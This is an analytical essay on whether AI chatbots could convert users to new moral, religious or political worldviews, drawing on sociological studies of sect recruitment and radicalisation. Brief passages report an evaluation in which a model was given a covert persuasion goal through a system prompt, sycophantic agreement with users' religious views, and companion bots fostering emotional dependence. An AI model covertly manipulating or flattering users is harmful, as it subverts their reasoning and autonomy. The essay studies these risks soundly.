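# Risks of AI Systems Inducing Moral and Ideological Conversion in Users

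## What conversion is, and how it differs from persuasion

Conversion means giving up one ordered moral, political or religious view of the world for another. The word is most closely associated with religion, as in the story of Paul on the road to Damascus, but sociologists and philosophers also use it for people who become communists or come to think it wrong to eat animals. Researchers have linked conversion to friendships with people who already hold the new view, personal crisis, strong emotion, long and frequent contact, and public commitment. Chatbots now talk with people about God, morality and politics. Whether they could convert someone, rather than just change their mind on a point or two, depends partly on what counts as conversion.

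Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure something much smaller than conversion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model, and then rated it again. A shift from 40 to 46 on a question of public policy might matter a good deal across an electorate, but the next morning a person who made that shift would still have the same friends, faith and story about their childhood. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a much larger change in a German woman who had taken an interest in a small sect on the American West Coast. Its members expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. They needed eleven months of pressure to get her to leave her private apartment for their shared house. Within two months she went from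 lukewarm belief to total dedication. She deplored her earlier "self-centered life" and later returned to Germany as a missionary.

Lofland and Stark define conversion as replacing one ordered view with another, and their first example is the passage from Catholicism to communism. They deliberately exclude the revival-meeting sense of the word, in which a person comes to care more about a creed they already accept. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, include that sense, so a nominal believer who becomes fervent can also be a convert. The difference matters for AI because a chatbot that only made users more fervent about creeds they already held would convert many people under the wider definition and nobody under the narrower one. The narrower definition is easier to apply because it requires an old view that the person has dropped.

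Lofland and Stark also had to decide whom to count. A convert's own declaration was the obvious evidence, but declarations cost nothing, and the core members thought several people who professed the doctrine insincere. Counting only those who gave time, energy and money would have left out four people who did no more than profess belief and whom every core member accepted as a convert. So Lofland and Stark split the category. Verbal converts sincerely profess the new view but take no active part. Total converts also act on it at a cost: in this sect they typically lived communally, paid their wages into a common treasury and spent their spare time looking for recruits. (The same paper sets out a seven-condition model of how people get that far.)

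Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, argues that a change in a single belief is not conversion unless so much depends on that belief that the rest of the person's thinking changes too. For Faulkner, conversion involves a break between a "before" and an "after", where the person beforehand could neither see nor reason their way to what they will later believe. Stenmark (2026), in *A model of worldview formation*, distinguishes conversion from revision with the invented case of Eve, a Christian whose nine-year-old brother dies. Eve revises her worldview if she stops believing that God has a specific plan for every individual but remains a Christian, and converts if she becomes a Buddhist. Stenmark acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two. This makes conversion harder to measure and is a good reason to look for several signs of it instead of one threshold.

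### How converts talk

Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement, and noticed that some members talked differently from others. Membership did not explain the difference, since people can join a group and attend its meetings without adopting its outlook. Snow and Machalek concluded that researchers can identify converts by the form of their talk, and they describe four properties of it.

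Converts reinterpret their past, which Snow and Machalek call biographical reconstruction. A sixteen-year-old member looked back on a life of weekends, boys and getting high and decided that she had been "really a bum". Snow and Machalek warn that this makes converts unreliable sources on their own conversion, because they tend to describe their old life as worse than it was, without meaning to deceive anyone.

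Converts also adopt a master scheme of explanation, in which one kind of cause accounts for everything. The writer Arthur Koestler, recalling his turn to communism in 1931, wrote that it gave him "an answer to every question". The new scheme often changes who or what converts blame. Nichiren Shoshu converts who used to blame their parents or society began to blame themselves, whereas people who join political movements tend to stop blaming themselves and blame the system.

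Converts also suspend analogical reasoning, which means they refuse to compare their new view with its rivals. When a recruit said that *shakubuku*, the movement's recruiting, was just what the Hare Krishna and Jesus people did in the streets, a convert of several years objected that *shakubuku* was an act of mercy, while proselytising meant putting pressure on people. Finally, converts embrace the role of convert in every part of life. One aspiring tennis professional, who had once thought the game a joke, felt at two tournaments that the matches were for world peace.

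Talk alone is weak evidence of conversion, though, because a newcomer could pick up the phrases in a few weeks. Snow and Machalek themselves distrust dramatic public testimony. They contrast George Whitefield, an eighteenth-century preacher who roused crowds and moved on, with John Wesley, who gathered the people he roused into societies. Late in life Whitefield called his own followers "a rope of sand" and conceded that Wesley had been right.

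### Five markers of conversion

Taken together, these accounts suggest five markers. The list is a synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it in this form.

- Breadth of belief change: opinions shift on many subjects at once, because the person now explains them all by the same scheme.
- A changed account of oneself: the person retells their past as error or blindness and describes themselves by the new view.
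- Persistence: the change outlasts the occasion that produced it.
- Costly action: the person gives up time, money, work or relationships for the new view.
- A change in whom one associates with and trusts.

The idea that conversion lasts has wide support outside the study of religion. *Defining Transformative Experiences* (Chirico, Pizzolante and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers on transformative experiences agree that these have lasting effects on beliefs, identity and values. The idea that converts change their company comes from Lofland and Stark, who found that conversion in the sect they studied amounted to adopting the opinions of one's friends. This change need not be a complete break with the past. *A Review of The Oxford Handbook of Religious Conversion* (Ozyurek, 2016) describes German converts to Islam who kept their German names and formed German-speaking communities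 with the children and grandchildren of Muslim immigrants. The refusal to compare has no marker of its own, but it shows when converts lose trust in rival sources.

Conversion doesn't have to be religious. Schwenkler's *Risking Belief* gives three examples of beliefs whose loss could be a conversion: that God exists, that government should represent the will of the people, and that it is wrong to eat animals when other food is available. For Schwenkler, it matters that the old belief is central to the person's worldview or way of life and that the new belief is far from it. A political conversion can be very broad. The Italian writer Ignazio Silone reported that when he became a communist, life, death, love, good and evil all changed their meaning or lost it. Conversion can also be moral. Suppose two people stop eating meat. One does so on a doctor's advice and has changed a habit. The other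 has converted, provided the change lasts, because she comes to think of slaughter as killing in the full sense, looks back with shame on years of eating meat, leaves the family butcher's shop and spends her weekends with other activists.

A person can show some markers of conversion without others. A verbal convert has changed beliefs but given up nothing for them. Lester, the most intellectual member of the sect Lofland and Stark studied, turned his life over to its leader, but for some weeks afterwards he could not reconcile her doctrine with his intellect. A test of beliefs alone would have missed his conversion during those weeks.

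### Radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to adopt an extremist ideology, whether or not violence follows. *Psychological Mechanisms Involved in Radicalization and Extremism* lists a similar definition alongside others that include violence. *Notice, check, share* (2026), official British guidance for staff in schools, health services and local government, uses the word more narrowly, for the process in which a person comes to legitimise terrorist violence. Yet the official *Prevent duty toolkit for local authorities* also describes people who first subscribe to an extremist ideology and only then come to support terrorism. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* says the dispute over whether belief or violence defines radicalisation is largely unresolved.

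The wide definition of radicalisation is better for studying conversion. Fewer than 1% of radicalised people commit violence, according to *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, so a definition that required violence would miss nearly everyone whose worldview had changed. The systematic review *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* treats extremist opinions and terrorist acts as separate outcomes, much as Lofland and Stark separated professing a belief from acting on it. The parallel is loose, because a total convert to an extremist creed may act on it without ever hurting anyone, for example by handing out leaflets every weekend.

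Ferguson and Binks, in *Understanding Radicalization and Engagement in Terrorism through Religious Conversion Motifs*, think that theories of religious conversion can help to explain radicalisation. A research note, *Radicalization*, goes further and calls radicalisation a sub-type of conversion. It finds much in common between Lofland and Stark's model of conversion and several models of radicalisation, which is suggestive, but its data are weaker evidence. They compare converts with non-converts among 408 foreign fighters, and similar involvement in suicide missions does not show that becoming a fighter was itself a conversion. Some cases do not fit, because a person with an interest in violence but no ordered view of the world has not converted to anything. Prevent, the British programme that takes referrals of people who may be drawn into terrorism, still receives a significant number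 with no ideology, according to the Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026).

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

The markers describe a result but not how it came about. Persuasion in the broad sense, as Akbulut and colleagues use the word, covers any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses evidence and reasons that the person can examine, and it succeeds only if they hold up. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion removes some of a person's options by force or, in the definition that *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives for dealings between AI agents, attaches penalties to them by threat.

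Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassed reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds difficulties with each. Nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative, yet the target usually sees what is going on. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking appeal to feeling, but they are not obviously manipulative. This uncertainty matters for conversion because charm is among the encyclopedia's examples of manipulative tactics, and Lofland and Stark's converts grew fond of members of the sect while they still doubted its doctrine. No definition settles in advance whether affection weakened their reasoning or gave them a fair reason to keep listening.

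Conversions happen by all of these routes. Stenmark describes a Christian who studies the Qur'an, talks with Muslims and reflects until she is convinced. The sect Lofland and Stark studied recruited mainly by deception, sending members to religious gatherings posing as fellow seekers. As an example of coercion, Lofland and Stark cite Edgar Schein's research on prisoners, in which the strongest influence was a prisoner's identification with a more reformed cellmate. The philosopher Janet Soskice, whom Stenmark quotes, came to Christianity without anyone persuading her, after she felt a presence of love in the shower.

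Scholars disagree about whether rational persuasion can lead to conversion. If nobody can reason from the old view to the new, as Faulkner holds, then argument alone should never convert anyone. Schwenkler assumes that conversion can come through the proper use of reason. Stenmark's account of gradual conversion suggests that this can happen when evidence against the old view builds up until the person can no longer ignore it. So argument can lead someone to give up the old view, even where it cannot prove the new one in the old one's terms.

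The word "conversion" does not imply that the change was good or bad. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it subverts a person's deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the new belief or conduct is bad for the person. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a woman into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. She is better off, but an honest method would still have been preferable. Converts cannot easily judge the outcome themselves because, as Schwenkler points out, the change looks like an impairment beforehand and an improvement afterwards. Outsiders are not neutral either. Ozyurek studied why some 3,000 converts to Christianity in Turkey, a country of 70 million, became the target of physical and political attacks. Most of the converts Ozyurek met in Turkey and Germany had no idea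 that anyone could see them as a threat. By contrast, the parents of one Nichiren Shoshu convert found that, apart from his habit of relating everything to karma, their son was more pleasant company than before.

### The features of chatbots that matter

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or business gives a language model before the conversation starts, usually out of the user's sight. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give their model a covert goal, and anyone else who controls the prompt can likewise try to steer how a chatbot influences users. Memory across sessions lets a chatbot store what a user said last week and bring it up today, instead of starting each conversation with no knowledge of the user. A companion chatbot is designed for an ongoing, emotionally intimate relationship with the user. Of all chatbots, it is the most similar to the friends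 through whom people joined the sect that Lofland and Stark studied.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who felt, on religious matters, "like the system was confirming my conclusions", and others who worried that AI reinforces people's beliefs where a religious tradition would challenge them. Sycophancy could aid conversion when a user has partly left one worldview and is exploring another, because the model may agree with the new one. Otherwise, it would seem to leave people's beliefs as they are.

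## The seven-condition model of conversion and how it fared in tests

Lofland and Stark also proposed seven conditions to explain why so few people joined the sect when, in principle, anyone in America could have. Their model became the most cited in conversion research, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, and other sociologists spent much of the next two decades testing it on other groups. Two of the conditions, friendship with members and frequent contact with them, held up better in those tests than the other five. A friendly, always available chatbot also seems more able to imitate these two than the others.

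The sect was an early American branch of the Unification Church, Sun Myung Moon's Korean religious movement. A missionary whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee brought its doctrine to the Pacific Northwest in 1959. Lofland and Stark observed the group as participants from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had taken an interest without converting. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on all seven conditions for 15 of them. Everything they knew about the 21 fitted the model. This was a weak test because they had built the model from the same people, and they warned that it might not generalise.

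### The seven conditions

Three of the conditions are predisposing, meaning they describe a person before any contact with the group. One of these, tension, is a lasting, acutely felt gap between how someone's life is and how they think it should be. For example, Elmer, a plywood worker who had twice failed at college, saw himself as a young Edison and was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle. Lofland and Stark thought converts had much the same kinds of problems as other people but felt them more sharply and for longer.

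A person must also have a religious problem-solving outlook. Several people who met other conditions of the model thought of their problems in psychiatric terms and never converted. One former soldier alternated between the sect's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide between a religious and a psychiatric explanation of his problems.

The last predisposing condition is that people see themselves as religious seekers, dissatisfied with conventional churches and looking for something better. One convert had been going to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist service in the evening. Before converting, seekers shared only two general beliefs with the sect: that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose.

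The other four conditions are situational, meaning they concern what happens around the time a person meets the group. One is a turning point, when a person's old lines of action have ended or failed. Merwin, for example, had gone bankrupt after the city condemned a house he had bought to rent to students. Another convert had just failed his doctoral qualifying exams.

An affective bond is an emotional tie between a potential convert and someone who holds the new view. In this sect, the bond usually came before belief, and the first conversions spread through existing friendships. Miss Lee won over Bertha, who was followed by her friends Minnie Mae and Alice, Alice's husband Merwin, and Merwin's coworker Elmer.

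A convert's ties outside the group must be weak or must stop discouraging conversion. One newly married student grew close to the members and began to profess their doctrine, but his wife could not accept it. He announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

Those six conditions were enough to make someone a verbal convert. Becoming a total convert also took intensive interaction, by which Lofland and Stark meant prolonged contact with committed members, daily and even hourly. Bertha and her neighbours professed the doctrine for many months without doing much about it. That changed when Miss Lee moved in with Alice and Merwin, a few dozen yards from the others. If one of them began to waver, someone was now nearby to talk them through what they called an "attack of Satan".

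The conditions need not arise in this order. Someone may have been a seeker for years before being one makes any difference. Lofland and Stark claim that each condition is necessary and that all seven together are sufficient, at least for this group.

### The funnel in numbers

Lofland and Stark picture the model as a funnel in which each condition reduces the number of people who could still convert. They give no figures for how many pass each stage, so the rates in this table are invented. Each rate applies only to people who have met all the conditions above it. The table starts with a million adults who have heard the group's message.

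| Condition | Invented share who meet it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 30% | 300,000 |
| Religious problem-solving outlook | 40% | 120,000 |
| Sees self as a seeker | 10% | 12,000 |
| Turning point | 25% | 3,000 |
| Affective bond | 20% | 600 |
| Weak outside ties | 25% | 150 verbal converts |
| Intensive interaction | 40% | 60 total converts |

None of these rates is tiny, yet only 60 people in a million pass all seven stages. Even if half the people who reached each stage passed it, fewer than one in a hundred would complete all seven. A sect can therefore be very persuasive to the few people who suit it and still stay small.

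The result depends heavily on which conditions are necessary. If a person needed only the affective bond and the intensive interaction, still at rates of 20% and 40%, the same million people would produce 80,000 total converts. The actual rates would presumably be lower, because people who are content and settled are harder to befriend into a new religion. But a chatbot with millions of users would be much more worrying if the predisposing conditions did not matter.

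### The test on Nichiren Shoshu

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, checked each condition against the Buddhist movement that Snow had joined as an observer. They used his field notes, interviews with fifteen core members, and 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, randomly sampled at six a month for seven of the years between 1966 and 1974.

The testimonies seemed to support the tension condition. In 69% of them the writer mentioned a spiritual problem before joining, such as a lack of purpose or a sense of powerlessness, and the average member listed about three problems in all. Snow and Phillips give two reasons to doubt this evidence. There was no control group, so nobody could say whether the converts had been more troubled than their neighbours. Ordinary Americans also reported problems in a 1957 University of Michigan survey, in which roughly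 75% had had trouble raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Some converts also said they had noticed their problems only after joining. One man now considered his earlier self a total loser but recalled, "I thought I was pretty cool." The newspaper was also partly a recruiting tool, which gave contributors a reason to describe a bleak past.

The other predisposing conditions did worse. Only 330 of the testimonies had usable information on these points. In 22% of those, the writer had thought about problems in religious terms or had been a religious seeker, and in 35% the writer had looked to drugs, alcohol, diet, exercise and the like. One woman had considered herself a political revolutionary before she decided that the real revolution was inside her.

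The evidence on turning points was harder to interpret. In 72% of the usable testimonies, the writer mentioned a lost job, a divorce or another event that could count as a turning point. But converts seldom used the phrase for these events. They kept it for moments inside the movement, such as a convention in San Diego where a nurse who had been a member for some time found real faith. Snow and Phillips conclude that a turning point may be a product of conversion rather than a cause. That is a good argument against trusting the convert's label, but it is less convincing as an argument against the events themselves, because a job loss happened whatever the convert later calls it. A comparison with other young Americans would have helped here too.

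Converts also did not have to drift away from outsiders. The movement had no communal houses, and it encouraged members to maintain their friendships because every friend was a possible recruit. Relations could even improve as members learned to blame themselves. One woman stopped blaming her roommate for their quarrels and found that they could get along.

That left two conditions, bonds with members and intensive interaction. Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of the converts and thirteen of the fifteen most active members of the group Snow belonged to. Strangers had recruited the rest, often on the street, but the recruits Snow knew seemed to convert only after they became attached to someone in the group. The group organised intensive interaction by holding discussion meetings four evenings a week and giving each newcomer a junior leader. This leader, usually the person who had recruited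 them, answered questions, visited them at home to help them chant and took them out recruiting. Snow and Phillips argue that conversion of any kind is "highly improbable" without such bonds and contact.

They may be right, but the testimonies do not prove it. The objection that they raise against tension also applies to friendship, since the newspaper printed nothing by friends of members who came to a meeting, disliked it and went home. If members mostly invited people they knew, most converts would have been friends of members even if friendship had no effect on who converted. (Later studies of social networks have tried to deal with this.)

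### Other groups and people who did not convert

*What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies, including the original one, of groups ranging from Hare Krishna and the Mormons to a UFO cult. Affective bonds mattered in eight of the ten, and seekership and weakened outside ties in six each. Greil and Rudy say that intensive interaction was important in all ten, which slightly overstates their evidence. They list no evidence on this for the Mormons, and the UFO cult discouraged its members from spending much time together. They count the cult anyway because it demanded so much commitment.

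The Mormons and the UFO cult were also the exceptions on affective bonds. Greil and Rudy doubt that either case involved conversion, because the study of Mormons contained no evidence that members' outlook had changed, and many recruits to the UFO cult had held similar beliefs for years. These doubts are reasonable, but if researchers reclassify every case without a bond as something other than conversion, no case can count against the claim that conversion requires one.

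Greil and Rudy's most useful finding is that the model fits some groups much better than others. Seekership and weakened outside ties seem necessary when a group carries a stigma and expects members to leave their old jobs and families. In a group like Nichiren Shoshu, where members keep their ordinary lives, people can discover the movement through a friend without seeking anything, and nobody has to cut them off from critics. Someone can adopt a new view by talking to a chatbot without moving house or even telling anyone, so the second kind of group is probably the better comparison. Greil and Rudy gave up on finding one sequence of stages for all conversions and recommended studying how organisations arrange contact between people.

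Max Heirich's 1977 research on Catholic Pentecostals was one of the few of these studies to include people who had not converted. Greil and Rudy report that many of the Pentecostals remembered high levels of tension, but so did a matched sample of people who had not joined. This is better evidence against tension as a condition for conversion than anything in the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies. However, Catholics who become Pentecostal Catholics keep most of their creed, so many of them did not convert in Lofland and Stark's narrower sense of the word.

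Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) later compared spiritual converts with people who had changed religiously in some other way and with people who had not changed. The two groups that had changed differed from the unchanged group in their earlier experiences, but hardly differed from each other. So some earlier experiences may be associated with religious change in general rather than with conversion specifically.

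### Why converts are poor witnesses

Most of this evidence comes from converts looking back. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon calls this a conundrum, because sociologists want to use a convert's story to explain the conversion, but the convert tells the story from a viewpoint that the conversion created. Snow and Machalek had already noticed that converts make their old lives sound worse. McKinnon goes further and thinks Lofland and Stark may have mistaken the parts of a conversion story for the stages of the conversion process.

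McKinnon takes his account of stories from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. A story has to begin with something wrong, its main character must be someone who could plausibly end up where they do, and often there is a moment when the outcome suddenly makes sense. In a conversion story, tension is what is wrong at the start, the religious outlook and the seeking make the character plausible, and the turning point is the moment when everything becomes clear. Anyone who explains how they came to join a strange religion is therefore likely to mention all four, whatever their life was like at the time. They need not lie or exaggerate to do so. The same person would choose quite different events from the same life for a job application or a divorce petition.

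Religious groups also have their own customs for telling conversion stories. Jehovah's Witnesses tend to describe a slow, measured recognition of the truth. Neo-pagans often say they were always this way, so a researcher who took them at their word would conclude that they had never converted. But most of those in the study McKinnon cites had previously been active in other religions.

Some of Lofland and Stark's evidence does not have this weakness. Lester, for example, told an observer about his doubts while he still had them. But Miss Lee's five converts in the Northwest, including Elmer and Merwin, had joined by the end of 1960, more than a year before the fieldwork started. What Lofland and Stark knew of their earlier frustrations came from memory, though relatives and neighbours could confirm some of it. In general, the study is more reliable on what happened inside the group than on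 people's lives before they met it.

Greil and Rudy suggest trusting converts' accounts of events more than their accounts of feelings or motives. A woman probably remembers correctly which friend took her to her first meeting, but she is less reliable about how unhappy she was that spring. Bonds may have done well in the tests, and tension badly, partly because bonds are easier to remember accurately. The failure of tension in these studies is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks.

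Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring people before anyone knows who will convert, and by also tracking those who don't. The Unification Church's recruiting workshops made this possible, and they also became the main evidence in an argument about whether the church was brainwashing people.

### Workshops and the brainwashing dispute

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed guests through a 21-day sequence of workshops and gave them psychological tests along the way. Of the guests, 71% dropped out after the opening two-day workshop, another 20% dropped out later, and 9% joined the church. People who stayed after the first two days felt closer to the group than those who left, and they accepted more of its creed. The joiners and the late dropouts scored the same on both measures, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group.

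This is some of the best evidence for any of the seven conditions, and it supports one that Snow and Phillips had rejected. It also agrees with Greil and Rudy's view that outside ties matter most when a group is stigmatised and demanding. Twenty people in a hundred had come to believe and to like the members about as much as the joiners did, but left without joining. There is also some support for tension. According to Greil and Rudy, Galanter found that workshop participants scored lower on well-being than a matched population of non-members. Perhaps unhappiness made people more willing to attend, while their friends and family had more influence on whether they stayed.

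By this time there was a fierce public argument over whether new religions brainwashed their recruits. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and hold them until they renounced their new faith, and the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978 made many people more willing to believe in mind control. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society traces the brainwashing theory to research on Chinese re-education, on American prisoners in the Korean War and on Stalin's purge trials. Its supporters held that leaders of new religions had adopted the communists' techniques and that young people were relatively helpless against them. Most sociologists who studied the recruits disagreed. They described people who compared the alternatives, negotiated over what they would have to do and believe, and made up their own minds. James Richardson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, is a sociologist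 who shared their view. Lofland also moved toward it and later encouraged students of conversion to examine "how people go about converting themselves".

Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, collected the most detailed figures. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, all from 1978 and 1979. Reviewing her book on the movement, The Spectator (1984) reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4% were full-time members two years later. To win converts, recruiters never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments, including one to Barker on her beautiful nose. The reviewer concluded that these methods "work a bit, but not very well".

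Barker's access to the movement calls for some caution, because a movement that invites a researcher in presumably hopes for a more favorable account. Barker (2011) recalls that the idea came from a member who worried that another sociologist had learned about the church only from a disaffected former member and the press. However, her figures are close to Galanter's, and a church that wanted to look successful would have had little reason to show that nine in ten guests did not stay.

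Those figures rule out the strong version of the brainwashing theory. If the workshops had been irresistible, most guests would have joined, and most of those who joined would have stayed for at least two years. Galanter's finding about outside ties is also evidence against it, because guests with closer relationships elsewhere could believe the creed and be fond of the members but still leave.

The 4% joining rate does not show that the people who joined did so freely. Critics of the church have pointed out that 4% is remarkably high for one weekend of recruiting when joining means full-time membership of a demanding movement. A method can also bypass one person's judgement and fail with nearly everyone else. The joining rate measures how well the recruiting worked, but whether it was manipulative depends on what recruiters did and what they concealed. The members who had earlier posed as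 fellow seekers were deceiving people even when nobody joined.

Testimony cannot easily settle the question either. Members said they had chosen their faith, while many who had left said they had been victims of mind control. McKinnon's conundrum applies to both groups. People who leave a religion also tell their story from their present viewpoint, which makes it neither more nor less true.

We also can't use the workshop rates to estimate how many chatbot users might convert. The guests had volunteered to spend two days with a religious movement, unlike most people who open a chatbot for a task such as fixing a spreadsheet. But the guests could go home on Sunday night, and 71% of those in Galanter's study did not return. Chatbot users have the chatbot at home, and many use it again the next day for reasons unrelated to religion or politics.

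## Social bonds with the source of the new view

Young Oon Kim, known by the pseudonym "Miss Lee", won no converts with her first public talks in America. Everton recounts in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013) that her first three converts were friends she made after becoming a lodger in the home of one of them. When Lofland and Stark began observing her sect, it had still never attracted a stranger.

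Liking someone can lead a person to adopt their beliefs. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and befriends a colleague who belongs to a strict church. After some months, she cares what her friend thinks of her and avoids saying things that might end the friendship. She also hears her friend's explanation of events more often than any other, and she hears it from someone she knows to be kind and sensible. She begins to find it obvious and to feel that her old view is the one that needs defending. Meanwhile, she sees less of the people back home who would have argued with it. She could come to accept the creed in this way without hearing a good argument for it, though her friend may have some.

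Stark argues in *The Basis of Mormon Success* that people convert when their ties to members outweigh their ties to non-members. This rule helps explain an apparent contradiction in the research. According to *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, some scholars of political movements stress that dense networks help a movement to emerge, while sociologists of religion have stressed that potential converts lack a substantial network. Both can be right if recruitment depends on the balance of ties. A student whose friends are all going to a protest has many ties that favor joining, while a lonely newcomer may need only one friend in a church because they have no competing ties.

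### Friends as recruiters

The best-known figures come from the Mormon church, which keeps careful records of its missionary work. In 1980, Stark and William Bainbridge published an analysis of the records for all missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. One contact in a thousand produced a convert when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half of contacts when they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

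Stark points out that missionaries often arrive after friends or relatives have brought someone to a serious level of interest. The 50% rate therefore describes people near the end of the conversion process, while the 0.1% rate describes anyone who answered the door. Because the two groups differ in this way, the gap between the rates does not show that friendship makes conversion 500 times more likely.

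Sometimes a Mormon suggested a person to the missionaries, who then visited without saying who had sent them. According to Everton's essay, these covert referrals succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 8% when the missionaries named the member. Naming the member added very little, so most of the jump from 0.1% must have another cause. Members may have been good at guessing which of their acquaintances would be interested, or those acquaintances may have already grown fond of a Mormon and needed no reminder. Only the second explanation involves an affective bond, and the figures don't show which is right.

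The church itself put its faith in friendship. Its publications advised members to befriend their neighbours, especially newcomers, and to leave religion until later.

David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson published a wider comparison in the same year, of groups as different as Catholic Pentecostals and the March of Dimes, a health charity. In Everton's summary, every group but one had recruited more than half its members through relatives, friends and acquaintances, and several had recruited over 90% that way. The exception was Hare Krishna, which recruited in public places because it required members to cut their outside ties, leaving them no outside friends to invite. Like the testimonies from Nichiren Shoshu, these figures don't include people who declined a friend's invitation to join.

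Everton thinks recruitment through social ties is as close to a law as social science gets. Lewis (2014) disagrees in *Social Networks and Conversion*, citing data on a variety of new religions that people did not always first encounter mainly through their social networks. Lewis adds that recruitment patterns change as a movement develops, and that researchers have missed this because they usually study a group at one point in time. Evidence from China is also mixed. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton cites one study in which illegal house churches recruited a substantial number of people from outside their members' networks, and another in which 90% of rural Christians had first encountered Christianity through someone they knew.

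Users have no tie to a chatbot when they first use it, so for AI the dispute over first contact matters less than what happens afterwards. If the people Nichiren Shoshu recruited on the street are typical, a tie formed after the first meeting can be as effective in converting someone as an old friendship.

### Acting on a belief, and acting without one

*How strong are strong ties?* (2009) offers a better test of social ties because its survey data on invitations to protest include people who declined. Among people of high socioeconomic status, a strong tie to the recruiter roughly doubled the chance of accepting, but it had no effect among people of low status. The paper's explanation is that a strong tie motivates people to go, but only those with enough resources can act on that motivation.

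Freedom Summer offers a comparison with much higher stakes. This 1964 project recruited college students from across the United States to help register Black voters in Mississippi. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) compares the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but never turned up. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

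Since everyone in the comparison had applied, sympathy with the cause is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Committed activists may have had more activist friends but gone to Mississippi because of their commitment rather than their friendships. Even if the friendships led people to go, this was not conversion, because the people who stayed home presumably also thought that Black Americans should be able to vote. In Lofland and Stark's terms, the study is about what separates people who profess a view from people who make sacrifices to act on it.

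Social ties can also lead people to act on a view without believing it. Everton describes research by Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat that used a 1979–80 survey of Black Americans. They argued that in the rural South, where the church had long been the centre of community life, some people went to services mainly to avoid disapproval, and would go just often enough to keep their standing. In the survey, 41% of respondents in the rural South attended a few times a month, compared with 21% outside the South. People who saw their friends more often also went to church more, but only in the South. Contact with friends is a crude measure of social pressure, as Everton says, but the pattern fits the argument.

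A Mormon baptism or a name on a membership list shows that someone joined a group, but not that they adopted its beliefs, since people sometimes join to please a friend. Most network studies of recruitment measure joining, so they probably overstate how much friendship changes people's views of the world.

### One friend or a whole group

A bond with one believer also differs from membership in a group. One friend can make a creed seem respectable and answer questions about it, but in a group a newcomer hears the same view from several people, who can also notice when she misses a meeting. Everton reports that people in dense networks conform more than people in sparse ones, partly because others can watch them and gossip about them, and partly because they have more relationships they would hate to lose.

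Stark and Bainbridge found an example in a group that expected the world to end soon and had formed mainly among relatives. Only 14% of the leaders' direct kin quit, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders' kin, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. The leaders' families may have had other reasons to stay, including pride. Still, anyone in those families who gave up the belief risked losing their relatives, whereas a member with one friend in the group risked much less.

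A single bond may be enough to start a conversion but not to make it last. Bertha and her neighbours, for example, became total converts only once they had a committed believer close by. Persistence and personal sacrifice, two of the markers of conversion, seem to depend more on the group than on the first bond.

### Attachment to chatbots

People become attached to chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* gives several reasons people confide in them: chatbots are always available, don't judge, and don't expect users to listen to their troubles in return. It also cites studies in which users came to see chatbots as friends or confidants. Users who believe a chatbot has emotional needs can feel obliged to it, as they would to a demanding friend.

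Research on how AI companionship affects users has mixed results. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) cites four studies that link AI companionship with greater loneliness on average, and with growing emotional dependence in a subgroup of users. One is a longitudinal randomised trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. The paper also cites two reports in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika have said it stopped their suicidal thoughts, but other researchers have urged caution about that finding.

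A link between companionship and loneliness could arise because chatbots keep people away from their friends, or because lonely people seek out chatbots. The difference matters a great deal for mental health policy. It matters less for conversion. In either case, some of the most attached users may have few people around them who would question a new belief, which is roughly the position of Galanter's workshop guests who joined the Unification Church. (Loneliness is a feeling, though, and someone can be lonely in a large family.)

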